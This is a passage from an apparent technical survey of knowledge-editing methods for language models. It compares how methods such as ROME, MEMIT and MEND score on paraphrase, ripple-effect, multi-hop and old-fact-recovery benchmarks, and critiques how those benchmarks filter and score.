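The logical tests show the same limitation more clearly. The laws of probability require the probability of "true" after a sentence to equal the probability of "false" after its negation, but the two differed by an average of 0.22 before any edit and 0.23 after editing. The gaps for "and" and "or" were 0.34 and 0.21 both before and after. The model had not learned what these words mean, so its incoherence can't be attributed to editing.

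Only the true-or-false restatements got clearly worse. They are the closest thing to paraphrases in this language, which has no other way to reword a sentence. Completions and truth judgements are two ways to measure the same belief, so ideally the model would give "architect" after "Arthur Green occupation" the same probability as "true" after "Arthur Green occupation architect is". The average gap between the two probabilities was 0.40 before editing and 0.52 after. For Coates, the edited model gave the new university a high probability as a completion but did not rate the same claim as true.

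The model is also tiny by current standards, and Hase and colleagues expect that a larger one might do better on their test. They used only one editing method, which other studies had found competitive with ROME, and applied it only to the recall prompt. They also didn't fine-tune the model for truthfulness. By the standard of Hofweber and colleagues, all four of whom also worked on this experiment, such a model is probably not required to be coherent. The experiment therefore measures how far the model is from the Bayesian answers, but doesn't show that it is irrational. Benchmarks that draw their consequences from Wikidata can test whether larger models with ordinary training do better. Their answers are less exact, but the models they test understand negation.

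## Benchmark tests of paraphrases, portability and logical consequences

Larger models with ordinary training usually pass the tests closest to the recall item. After ROME edits to GPT-J, Meng and colleagues found the new object more probable than the old one on 99.1% of CounterFact's rewordings, compared with 18.6% before editing. Plain fine-tuning reached 96.6%, but MEND reached only 53.6%. In *Editing Large Language Models*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the stricter exact-match test to the same model and dataset, and ROME still passed on 86.6% of rewordings.

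The edited models were less confident on the rewordings than on the recall item, which these percentages don't show. Meng and colleagues also report the margin by which the new object's probability exceeds the old one's. On GPT-J, the average margin fell from 99.4 percentage points on the recall item to 74.1 on the rewordings for ROME, and from 71.5 to 11.0 for MEND. Facts that GPT-J had learned in pre-training showed no such drop. Before editing, the true object led by only 7.2 points on the recall item and 7.4 on the rewordings. So an edited fact seems more closely tied to one wording than an ordinary fact is, even when it passes the paraphrase test.

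Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. With the MEND edit, the generated text placed his expertise in medicine after one prompt, but after another it had him discover the neutron with the physicist Henri Becquerel. With the ROME edit, the text named the physician Joseph Lister as his colleague and credited Curie with the first vaccine. These details fit a career in medicine, but the edit doesn't entail any of them. A proper test of consequences needs questions with definite answers.

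### Aliases, reversed relations and one-step inferences

Yao and colleagues considered paraphrases too easy a test because they often change only a few words. They added three kinds of question to zsRE and called accuracy on them portability. Some questions replace the subject's name with an alias or synonym. Others reverse the relation and ask for the subject, given the new object. These use relations chosen as suitable for reversal, such as those that pair each subject with a single object. The rest need a one-step inference. For example, if an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, the expected answer to where he lived as a student changes from Dublin to Ann Arbor.

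For the inference questions, Yao and colleagues first checked that the model could correctly state the linking fact, such as where the University of Michigan is, and dropped the question if it couldn't. A wrong answer is therefore unlikely to be due to a missing linking fact. GPT-4 wrote the questions and human evaluators checked them.

The table gives their results for GPT-J. FT-L is fine-tuning restricted to one layer. T-Patcher adds a neuron to the last layer for each edit, and SERAC keeps edits in an external memory and passes matching questions to a second model. The last column, from the same study's CounterFact experiment, gives the percentage of answers outside the edit's scope that stayed the same.

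| Method | Alias of the subject | Reversed relation | One-step inference | CounterFact specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Patcher | 96.7 | 33.6 | 3.1 | 8.4 |
| IKE (in-context) | 88.8 | 93.0 | 55.4 | 35.6 |
| FT-L | 73.0 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| MEND | 42.5 | 0.0 | 11.3 | 93.8 |
| ROME | 37.4 | 46.4 | 50.9 | 93.6 |
| MEMIT | 27.7 | 47.7 | 52.7 | 97.2 |
| SERAC | 17.8 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 98.9 |

Methods that handle aliases better tend to disturb other subjects more. Across the seven methods, the rank correlation between the two columns is −0.86. The columns use different datasets, so this is only suggestive, but it fits a simple explanation: a model that gives the new answer to almost any question of the right form will also give it when the question uses an alias. If so, T-Patcher's 96.7% is poor evidence that the model has connected two names for one person.

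ROME's failures with aliases would be expected, because it stores the new fact under a key computed from the last token of the subject's name, and an alias that ends differently may not produce a similar enough key. Its results on reversed questions are harder to interpret. ROME stores each direction separately, yet the edited model answered 46.4% of reversed questions correctly. Yao and colleagues do not give the unedited model's score beside this one, so the model may have answered some of those questions correctly before the edit.

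On one-step inferences, ROME and MEMIT come close to IKE, which places the new fact in the prompt. GPT-J gets nearly half of these questions wrong even when the prompt contains the new fact, although it had already recalled the linking fact correctly. Much of the shortfall therefore probably comes from the model's difficulty in combining two facts, or from badly posed questions, rather than from how ROME writes the new fact. This result is much more favourable to weight editing than the 1% in the synthetic world.

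### The ripple set and its six criteria

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, gave the idea of a ripple effect a formal definition and built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test it. They represent a model's knowledge as a set of $N$ fact triples and an edit as a change to one of them:

$$K = \{(s_i, r_i, o_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}, \qquad \delta : (s, r, o) \rightarrow (s, r, o^*)$$

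The ripple effect $R(\delta)$ is the set of triples that the edit $\delta$ affects, and its size, $|R(\delta)|$, is the edit's severity. Changing Rome's country from Italy to France is a severe edit because it also changes facts such as the Colosseum's country. Giving the musician Prince a new sibling affects fewer facts. The full set can be very large, so RippleEdits tests only facts within two steps of the edit's subject or object.

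Cohen and colleagues illustrate their six criteria with an edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe, who is no relation, a sibling of Prince.

| Criterion | What the edited model should do | Prince example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Apply the rules that govern the relation | Carminowe's sibling is Prince |
| Compositionality I | Combine the edit with a fact about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's |
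| Compositionality II | Combine the edit with a fact that leads to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records now include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Give the new answer under another name | Prince Roger Nelson's siblings include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Keep other correct objects of the same relation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Keep facts about the subject that don't depend on the edit | Prince's mother is the same |

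The first four rows supply convergent evidence, and the last two supply discriminant evidence. The example for relation specificity is debatable. Cohen and colleagues hand-wrote rules for how relations depend on one another, and one rule infers that siblings have the same mother. Under that rule, Carminowe's mother becomes Prince's mother, but the example in the table requires her to stay the same. Either answer is defensible, because half-siblings can have different mothers. This is a small case of a problem Hase and colleagues raised, that an edit is compatible with several worlds but the answer key accepts only one.

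The facts come from Wikidata and cover 54 relations. The abstract reports 5,000 edits, but the three subsets add up to 4,000. One subset contains 2,000 true edits, based on facts that people added or changed in Wikidata during the 250 days after July 2022. The other two contain 1,000 false edits each. One of these takes its subjects from across Wikidata, including many obscure ones. The other uses popular subjects, whose Wikipedia pages were among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month between 2020 and 2022. To create a false edit, the researchers replaced the object with another of the same type, for example making London the capital of France. They used handwritten templates to turn the triples into questions, with an average of between 19 and 27 per edit.

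Cohen and colleagues inspected 200 of the questions and found that all made sense and 98.5% were grammatical. This check would rule out nonsense such as "The capital of Hilary Clinton is", but it did not establish that each expected answer follows from the edit.

### What the scores cover

Before calculating a score, Cohen and colleagues discard every edit that fails the recall item, along with test questions for which the unedited model lacked the relevant facts. If an edit gives someone a new mother, for example, they check that the model can name her children before asking about the person's new siblings. The score then counts how many consequences the model gets right for edits that pass the recall item, which is the measure needed to test that item.

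The filtering makes comparisons between methods less reliable, because each method passes the recall item on a different set of edits. A method could score well on consequences because only its easiest edits passed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), for example, applies RippleEdits to models that fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right, and to ordinary Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models for comparison. Between 18 and 99 of 100 edits to popular subjects passed the recall item, depending on the condition, so the paper warns against comparing the other scores directly.

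The original study tested models that are now old, from GPT-2 XL to GPT-3, and the table shows a selection of the results. An answer counts as correct if some name for the expected object appears within 20 tokens. LG is logical generalization, CI and CII are the two forms of compositionality, SA is subject aliasing, PV is preservation and RS is relation specificity.

| Model, method and subset | LG | CI | CII | SA | PV | RS | Average |
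|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME, recent | 15.2 | 29.5 | 50.5 | 90.3 | 99.4 | 60.0 | 57.5 |
| GPT-J, ROME, random | 53.8 | 40.8 | 49.9 | 93.8 | 15.2 | 39.4 | 48.8 |
| GPT-J, ROME, popular | 5.5 | 44.1 | 21.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 22.3 | 48.4 |
| LLaMA 7B, ROME, popular | 22.0 | 37.4 | 16.2 | 100 | 100 | 20.6 | 49.4 |
| LLaMA 7B, in-context, popular | 57.2 | 85.1 | 67.6 | 100 | 100 | 78.0 | 81.3 |

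Cohen and colleagues summarize the average accuracy of weight edits as 38 to 66%, but their tables range from 38.8% (MEND on GPT-2 XL with random subjects) to 71.4% (ROME on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX with recent facts). Both ranges make the edits look more successful than they are, because the average gives aliases and preservation as much weight as inferences. For ROME on GPT-J with popular subjects, the average is 48.4%, but the mean of the three criteria that require an inference is 23.5%.

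Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting, compared with the 37.4% that Yao and colleagues found for ROME on GPT-J. The filters probably explain part of this difference, since RippleEdits includes only successful edits and questions the model could already answer. Some of its aliases also contain the original name, as "Prince Roger Nelson" does.

Logical generalization for ROME on GPT-J fell from 53.8% with random subjects to 5.5% with popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because more facts depend on each edit. But relation specificity was also low for popular subjects, at 22.3%. The unedited model had correctly answered all of these questions, about matters such as a person's mother or birthplace, and after the edit it got more than three-quarters of them wrong. A model this damaged would fail many questions about consequences even if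 it had accepted the new fact. Yao and colleagues report milder damage in their own test of a subject's other attributes, where ROME left 78.9% of GPT-J's answers unchanged.

Weight edits had oddly uneven preservation scores, between 9.9% and 30.8% on random subjects but at least 97.6% on recent facts and popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues propose that correct knowledge is easier to retain for popular entities. That doesn't explain the high scores on recent facts, whose subjects averaged about 190 page views a day, much closer to the random subjects' 68 than to the popular subjects' 7,377. There is also only about one preservation question for every two edits, so these figures are less reliable than the others.

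### The in-context baseline and the kinds of error

Cohen and colleagues compared the weight edits with a prompt that begins "Imagine that" and states the new fact. On LLaMA 7B, the prompt scored between 81.3% and 82.8% across the three subsets, while ROME scored between 48.7% and 60.8%. On GPT-NeoX, the prompt scored about 12 points higher on average, although ROME was slightly ahead on recent facts.

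The prompt is a useful control. With the new fact in the prompt, LLaMA correctly answered 85.1% of the first kind of compositionality question for popular subjects and 67.6% of the second, compared with 37.4% and 16.2% after a ROME edit. The model evidently has many of the linking facts and can combine them with a new one, so limited reasoning can't explain all of its failures after ROME. The edit stores the new fact in the weights in a form that produces the right answer to the recall item, but the model uses it much less in its other answers.

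Cohen and colleagues read 200 wrong answers for each combination of method and model to see how the models failed. They labelled an answer "no effect" if it gave the old object, "abstaining" if it was something like "unknown" or "a mystery", and "noise" if it was another wrong object or unrelated text.

| Model and method | No effect | Abstaining | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 27% | 31% | 42% |
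| GPT-2 XL, in-context | 32% | 27% | 41% |
| GPT-NeoX, ROME | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-NeoX, in-context | 10% | 65% | 25% |
| LLaMA 7B, ROME | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |
| LLaMA 7B, in-context | 11% | 71% | 18% |

A database that stored the new entry and left the rest alone would make only "no effect" errors, which account for about a quarter of ROME's failures. In most failures, the edit changed the answer to the dependent question, but not to the right one.

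Abstaining can be reasonable. Someone who has just heard that Prince had a brother they didn't know about might well say they don't know his profession. After an in-context edit, GPT-3 abstained on 49 of 100 logical generalization questions, compared with 28 for LLaMA. Cohen and colleagues think this could explain GPT-3's lower score, in which case a larger model may lose marks on this test for appropriate caution.

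### Questions one to six steps from the edit

RippleEdits tests chains of at most two steps. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a benchmark called HalluEditBench, with chains of up to six. One chain starts with the founder of Amazon and asks for his spouse, her university, and then the university's city, state and country. Each edit corrects a fact that the model had got wrong, so accuracy on the recall item starts at zero. Many older datasets lack this guarantee. Before editing, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters correctly answered between 37% and 61% of the questions in three common editing datasets.

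With all seven editing methods, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were much less accurate on questions that needed two or more steps than on the recall item. The unedited models already answered some multi-step questions correctly, and most methods made them less accurate on these questions. Only an in-context edit improved on the unedited model, and only slightly.

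Huang and colleagues suggest that models memorize answers to some multi-step questions and so don't need the intermediate facts. Models may also guess some answers correctly, since the Amazon chain ends in the United States, as many such chains would. A portability score therefore means little without the unedited model's score beside it. If a model scores 45% before an edit and 40% after it, the scores are no evidence that the edit helped it answer those questions.

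GRACE leaves a model's original weights unchanged and stores each correction in a codebook, which it uses when the model's internal representation of a question closely matches a stored one. It had the best recall scores overall in HalluEditBench, but the edited models did worse than the unedited ones on rephrased, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions about the same facts.

### Old facts that remain deducible

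A model can also fail by keeping all the beliefs that supported the old fact, when an AGM contraction would remove some of them. *ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) tests for this failure. If an edit changes Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny, but the model still places him in Gryffindor and Gryffindor at Hogwarts, two questions are enough to recover the old fact.

Baser and colleagues find such chains by asking the model to reason step by step about a fact, extracting the facts it mentions and linking them into a graph. Human reviewers remove errors and add missing links. The resulting benchmark, KnowGIC, has 1,406 chains of one to five questions. For a chain of $n_i$ questions, let $R_i$ be the product of the probabilities that the unedited model gives the original answer at each step, and $R_i'$ the same product after editing. Indirect fact recovery is a weighted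 average of the ratios, in which shorter chains count for more:

$$\text{IFR} = \frac{\sum_i \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}} \cdot \frac{R_i'}{R_i}}{\sum_i \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the old fact is as recoverable as before, and a score of 0 means that every chain is broken. The product has an advantage over a conventional answer key because it falls to zero if any link breaks, so the model may give up either Harry's membership of Gryffindor or Gryffindor's place at Hogwarts. A separate preservation score, which differs from the RippleEdits criterion of that name, measures how well the model retains linked facts about other subjects. Together, the two scores favour a model that gives up Harry's membership of Gryffindor but retains Gryffindor's place at Hogwarts.

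After an AlphaEdit change to Llama 3 8B, the model passed the recall item for Harry's school, but 80 of 100 question chains could still elicit "Hogwarts". Recovery was 0.81 for chains of two questions and 0.74 for chains of three. It was 0.20 even for the direct question when the researchers sampled five responses. The table compares AlphaEdit with ROME on the whole benchmark.

| Model | Method | Recall item | Old fact recoverable (IFR) | Related facts preserved |
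|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 0.958 | 0.509 | 0.890 |
| Llama 3 8B | ROME | 0.833 | 0.134 | 0.685 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AlphaEdit | 1.000 | 0.496 | 0.869 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ROME | 0.708 | 0.332 | 0.669 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 1.000 | 0.461 | 0.663 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 0.792 | 0.196 | 0.500 |

Of the five methods tested, ROME suppressed the old fact most on all three models and preserved less related knowledge than any other. Its recall scores were also lower than AlphaEdit's. This looks more like general damage than careful removal of the facts that supported the old one, because damage to any link lowers the recovery score. AlphaEdit leaves nearby knowledge mostly intact, but that includes the knowledge that contradicts the edit.

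Some chains support the original fact more strongly than others. Baser and colleagues keep a path if it plausibly implies that fact, even if it doesn't entail it. For example, a student could take a class with a Hogwarts teacher while only visiting. The model also answers each link as a separate question, so a high score shows that its answers, taken together, are inconsistent with the edit, but not that the model would conclude from them that Harry went to Hogwarts.

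### Rules mined from a knowledge graph

Handwritten rules limit how many relations a benchmark can cover. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the rule-writing. They took the entities in two existing sets of edits, one from the multi-hop benchmark MQuAKE, and collected facts about them from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. The program AMIE3 then searched these facts for regularities, and a language model turned the resulting rules and facts into questions.

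They report a gap of up to 24% between direct and entailed facts. The largest gap came from constrained fine-tuning of GPT-2 Large, which scored 24.6 on direct questions and 0.45 on entailed ones. These are F1 scores, which measure word overlap between the model's answer and the expected one on a scale from 0 to 100. ROME on GPT-2 Medium scored 16.4 on direct questions and 8.7 on entailed ones. The direct scores are so low that most of the edits had apparently failed, and unlike Cohen and colleagues, the researchers did not restrict the comparison to edits that had worked. We can therefore learn little from the gap about whether a model that correctly recalls an edited fact also gets the entailed facts right.

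Many of the supposed consequences are also doubtful. In the paper's main example, changing the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian is supposed to change her husband's nationality too, because spouses typically share citizenship, but that is a probable consequence at best. The expected answer to a sample question about which college Carl Sagan studied at is "Cornell University", where he taught; his degrees were from Chicago. Another sample question is about his occupation, although the original question was about where he worked.

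The strangest result, from Knowledge Neurons on GPT-2 XL, supports this suspicion. The method scored 1.3 on direct questions and 14.3 on entailed ones. A more likely explanation than generalization is that many of the entailed questions don't depend on the edit, and that the method changed too little to spoil answers the model already had. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues regard the result as a promising sign of generalization, but a method can't spread a fact that it has failed to insert. Knowledge Neurons also failed on most edits in the studies by Meng and Yao and their colleagues.

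### Whether the criteria fail together

Cohen and colleagues' results for GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three subsets, don't fit the pattern we would expect if a single state, belief in the new fact, lay behind all the answers that ought to change. In that case, a method that produced the state more often should do better on every criterion. Some criteria would still have lower scores than others, because some inferences are harder. For popular subjects, LLaMA did worse on logical generalization than on either form of compositionality, even with the new fact in its prompt.

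| Method | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |

MEND is better than ROME at logical generalization and much worse at composition. This reversal holds in each of the three subsets, so averaging is unlikely to have produced it. Differences in difficulty between criteria can't explain it, because they would affect both methods in the same direction, so at least one other factor must contribute. That factor could be a second kind of updating, or a side effect of one method that helps or harms performance on particular questions. The filtering could also contribute, since the two methods passed the recall item on different edits.

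MEND's results differ even between closely related tests. It scored highest on logical generalization, which includes reversing symmetric relations such as "sibling", yet Yao and colleagues found that it answered none of their reversed questions correctly on GPT-J. Results also vary with the choice of subject. When ROME edited facts about popular rather than random subjects in GPT-J, logical generalization fell sharply, while the first kind of compositionality rose slightly, from 40.8% to 44.1%.

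HalluEditBench also tests whether edits withstand challenge. After the edited model answered the recall item, Huang and colleagues disputed its answer for up to ten turns. Models easily abandoned in-context edits, the method that did best on logical consequences. ROME and MEMIT edits to Llama 3 and Mistral held up almost unchanged, although they did not improve answers to multi-step questions. Huang and colleagues also found no noticeable correlation between a method's recall score and its specificity.

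It would therefore be a mistake to add the criteria up into one score for how well a belief has changed. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) partly does this, using the RippleEdits criteria but merging the two forms of compositionality into a single reasoning score. For ROME on GPT-J with popular subjects, that would combine scores of 44.1% and 21.0%.

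All of these comparisons use averages over many edits, so they don't show whether the same edits pass different criteria. If two criteria each have a 40% pass rate, the same 40% of edits could pass both, or different edits could pass each. If the same edits passed, some edits would be producing something like a belief and the rest would not. If the passes were unrelated, even the successes would look like separate associations. Cohen and colleagues' data could distinguish these cases, but their published tables give only the averages.

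## Multi-hop questions after an edit

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses longer chains of facts to examine more closely how recall relates to inference. For each chain, it measures both the model's recall of every separate fact and its answer to a question that needs them all.

### One chain and three scores

One of their chains begins with the film WALL-E. Andrew Stanton created it, Stanton's employer is Pixar, and Pixar has its headquarters in Emeryville. The multi-hop question asks where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters, without naming Stanton or Pixar. Two edits then make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The university employed Watt, and this fact is not edited. The correct answer changes from Emeryville to Beijing, and the model needs all three facts to reach it.

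Zhong and colleagues sampled such chains from Wikidata, each with two to four facts. They used 37 relations and only well-known entities, and dropped any chain containing a fact that GPT-J couldn't recall when asked about it separately. ChatGPT then wrote three versions of each multi-hop question. To make the edits, the researchers chose one or more facts in a chain at random, replaced each object with another that suits the relation, and followed the chain from the new object. They kept the result if it led to a different answer and GPT-J could recall the unedited facts in the new chain. Their experiments use 3,000 of the 9,218 chains, a subset they corrected in 2024 because some of its edits conflicted. A companion set, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 chains with real changes between 2021 and 2023, such as new heads of government.

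They report three scores. Edit-wise success is efficacy under another name. Instance-wise accuracy is the share of chains in which it recalls every fact, edited or not, when asked for them one at a time. Multi-hop accuracy is the share of chains for which it correctly answers at least one of the three versions of the question. For a single chain $C^*$ with questions $Q$ and new answer $a^*$, the last two are

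$$\text{Instance-wise} = \mathbf{1}\Big[\bigwedge_{(s,r,o)\in C^*} f'(s,r)=o\Big], \qquad \text{Multi-hop} = \mathbf{1}\Big[\bigvee_{q\in Q} f'(q)=a^*\Big]$$

The recall score is therefore strict, while the multi-hop score is lenient. A model could reach a multi-hop accuracy of 40.5% by answering only 13.5% of the individual questions correctly, if it got just one of the three versions right in each case counted as correct.

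The table gives the percentages for GPT-J. In the last column, the prompt includes worked examples that lead the model to write out the intermediate facts before answering (chain-of-thought).

| Method | Edit-wise | Instance-wise | Multi-hop | Multi-hop, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
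| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the edited models "fail catastrophically" on multi-hop questions, and that the methods hard-code new facts instead of integrating them.

### The unedited model as the standard

The first row of the table shows that GPT-J answered fewer than half of the questions that chain the original facts, even though it had learned all of those facts in pre-training and could recall every one. If failing a multi-hop question showed that a model didn't believe the facts involved, GPT-J would lack most of the beliefs we might want to credit it with. Edited facts should therefore be compared with pre-trained facts, for which multi-hop accuracy here is 40.5%. MEMIT falls 33.5 percentage points short of that baseline, compared with 93 points short of a perfect score.

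Models can fail a two-step question even when they can recall each fact separately. Researchers call this failure the compositionality gap, a term that *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces to work by Ofir Press and others. Much larger models still have this gap when they can't write out their reasoning. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested recent models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families on chains of Wikidata facts that the models could recall individually. With reasoning switched off, they correctly answered 37 to 64% of two-step questions from memory, but at most 12% of questions with four or more steps. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, they answered at least 94% correctly for chains of up to three steps.

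But 40.5% is probably a little too high as a standard, because the unedited model may answer some questions correctly without chaining facts. The chain-of-thought results show this when broken down by chain length. The last column covers chains of any length with a single edited fact.

| Method | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts | One edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 39.5 | 31.1 | 52.4 | 29.1 |
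| MEND | 11.3 | 13.4 | 9.6 | 12.7 |
| ROME | 37.3 | 10.0 | 7.7 | 23.7 |
| MEMIT | 23.3 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 16.7 |

GPT-J did best on the longest chains, even though each extra step is another chance to go wrong and accuracy should fall with length, as it does in *ImplicitHop*. Several of the sample four-fact chains end in answers a model can guess, like Washington, D.C., English or Asia. Such guesses rarely help after an edit, since a random replacement can make the answer hard to predict. Part of the fall in accuracy after an edit therefore reflects the loss of easy guesses and isn't evidence that the edit failed.

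The breakdown also makes "catastrophically" look too strong for ROME. On chains of two facts, ROME came within about two points of the unedited model, and on chains with one edit it kept about four-fifths of the unedited model's accuracy. Its accuracy collapsed on longer chains and on those with three or four edits. However, chain-of-thought makes the test easier. Once the model has written that James Watt created WALL-E, it can read the fact from its own text, much as it would after an in-context edit. The multi-hop question then becomes a series of recall items, so a correct answer is weaker evidence of a belief.

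### The ceiling on correlation

An obvious way to check the recall item is to correlate it with multi-hop success across chains. For two yes-or-no outcomes the usual measure is the phi coefficient. Let $p_1$ be the share of chains in which the model recalls every fact, $p_2$ the share in which it answers the multi-hop question, and $p_{12}$ the share in which it does both:

$$\phi = \frac{p_{12}-p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

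Phi is highest when the two successes overlap as much as possible. If $p_2$ is the smaller share, the most they can overlap is $p_{12}=p_2$, so that every correct multi-hop answer comes from a fully recalled chain. Substituting this gives

$$\phi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_2(1-p_1)}{p_1(1-p_2)}}$$

For MEMIT, $p_1$ is 0.913 and $p_2$ is 0.070:

$$\phi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{0.070 \times 0.087}{0.913 \times 0.930}} \approx 0.085$$

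Even if no chain ever succeeded without full recall, the correlation would look negligible. For ROME the ceiling is about 0.12, or 0.21 with chain-of-thought. Before editing, phi isn't defined at all, because recall is 100% and doesn't vary. A researcher who found a correlation of 0.08 after MEMIT edits and concluded that recall has nothing to do with multi-hop success would have the matter backwards, since 0.08 is almost as high as the data allow. (A strongly negative value would be informative, as phi could go as low as −0.89.)

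Conditional success rates avoid this problem by measuring the share of multi-hop questions the model gets right among chains whose facts it fully recalls. Before editing, this rate is exactly 40.5%. After editing, Zhong and colleagues' averages give only an upper bound. MEMIT's rate is at most 7.0/91.3, or 7.7%, which it would reach only if all its multi-hop successes came from fully recalled chains. The same calculation gives upper bounds of 8.7% for ROME and 13.2% for MEND. MEND has the highest bound of the three despite the worst recall. With chain-of-thought, ROME's rate is at most 23.5%, compared with 39.5% before editing.

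This is strong evidence that recall means something different for an edited fact than for a pre-trained one. When GPT-J recalls a whole chain of pre-trained facts, it also answers the chained question correctly about two times in five. When it recalls a chain that MEMIT has edited, it does so at most one time in thirteen. In Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, ROME edits raised instance-wise accuracy from 62.4% to 92.1%, presumably because many of them replaced facts the model couldn't recall, but multi-hop accuracy fell from 30.2% to 6.9%.

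### Which link the edit changes

An edit can change the first fact in a chain or a later one, and for ROME the difference is large. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited one fact in each of 599 two-step chains and used a prompt that encouraged GPT-J to answer directly. Their example question is which country the world's tallest building is in. Editing the first fact makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, so the answer becomes France, while editing the second puts the Burj Khalifa in Spain, so the answer becomes Spain.

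| Edit | Edited fact recalled | Other fact recalled | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fact, one layer | 92.5 | 90.8 | 28.3 |
| First fact, six layers | 97.5 | 88.3 | 23.3 |
| Second fact, one layer | 79.7 | 74.9 | 3.9 |
| Second fact, six layers | 91.6 | 50.1 | 39.8 |

After an edit to one layer, GPT-J recalled both facts in at least 83.3% of the first group of chains and 54.6% of the second. These are the smallest overlaps that the recall scores allow. Its success rate on chains where it recalled both facts was therefore at most 34% when the first fact had changed and about 7% when the second had. The question doesn't mention the Burj Khalifa, the subject of the second fact, so the model has to supply it internally and may do so only after the layer that holds the edit.

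He and colleagues propose writing the same fact into several layers. With six layers, two-step accuracy after second-fact edits rose tenfold, to 39.8%. But in these chains the edit target is also the right answer to the two-step question, so a model that outputs "Spain" too readily will pass. The other results suggest that this happened, since recall of the unedited first fact fell to about half and specificity on CounterFact dropped from 76.3% to 17.0%. After first-fact edits, where the edit target is the wrong answer to the two-step question, the extra copies lowered two-step accuracy. He and colleagues also report that the edited models tend to give the edited answer whatever the question.

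### Newer models and methods

GPT-J and the methods in Zhong and colleagues' table are from 2022 or earlier, so those figures are out of date. Later figures are hard to compare with them. Atri, Alaa and Hartvigsen (2025), in *Lifelong Model Editing with Graph-Based External Memory*, report 26.3% for ROME on GPT-J, compared with Zhong and colleagues' 7.4%, and 15.8% for the unedited model, compared with their 40.5%. Some of the newer scores, including those in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, also measure only whether the new answer is more probable than the old one.

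Low multi-hop scores can also mean that the edits failed. In *EtCon*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) made 1,000 edits to a model one after another, with one edited fact per chain, and let it answer freely. Two-step accuracy fell from 69.1% before editing to 13.9% with AlphaEdit. But the model recalled only 20.4% of the edited facts, so its two-step accuracy on the edits it recalled could have been as high as 68%, about the same as before editing. Another method, MMKE, had 9.3% recall but 22.9% accuracy on four-step questions, which suggests that many of its correct answers did not depend on the edited fact. EtCon's own method adds a reinforcement learning stage that rewards the model for reaching the new answer in its generated text. It reached 54.1% recall and 24.2% two-step accuracy.

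The best recent results come from methods that train the model to reason with the new fact. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduce one called CODE in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*. For each edit, they write a short story that explains the change, such as a diplomatic agreement that led to the Eiffel Tower's move to Rome. The unedited model answers questions with this story in its prompt, and they train the edited model to match those answers as closely as possible without the story. The story supplies some of the context that Hase and colleagues found missing from ordinary edits.

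The table gives multi-hop accuracy on counterfactual MQuAKE edits. The self-refutation column covers only edits from the two-step chains, and gives the share of answers to single-fact questions where the model stated the new fact and then took it back.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: two-step | Llama 3.1 8B: four-step | Qwen2.5 7B: two-step | Qwen2.5 7B: four-step | Self-refutation (Llama, Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
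| MEMIT | 10.3 | 3.5 | 31.3 | 18.5 | 24.2, 29.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 14.0 | 5.0 | 31.3 | 13.5 | 29.4, 30.8 |
| CaKE | 69.3 | 72.5 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 14.3, 28.6 |
| CODE | 67.0 | 61.0 | 75.3 | 75.5 | 6.5, 5.8 |

CaKE scores higher than CODE on multi-hop questions, but its training data include such questions. CODE trains only on single-fact questions, so its multi-hop accuracy is better evidence of generalization. CaKE also lowered Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 72.0% to 39.4% after 90 simultaneous edits, while CODE barely changed it.

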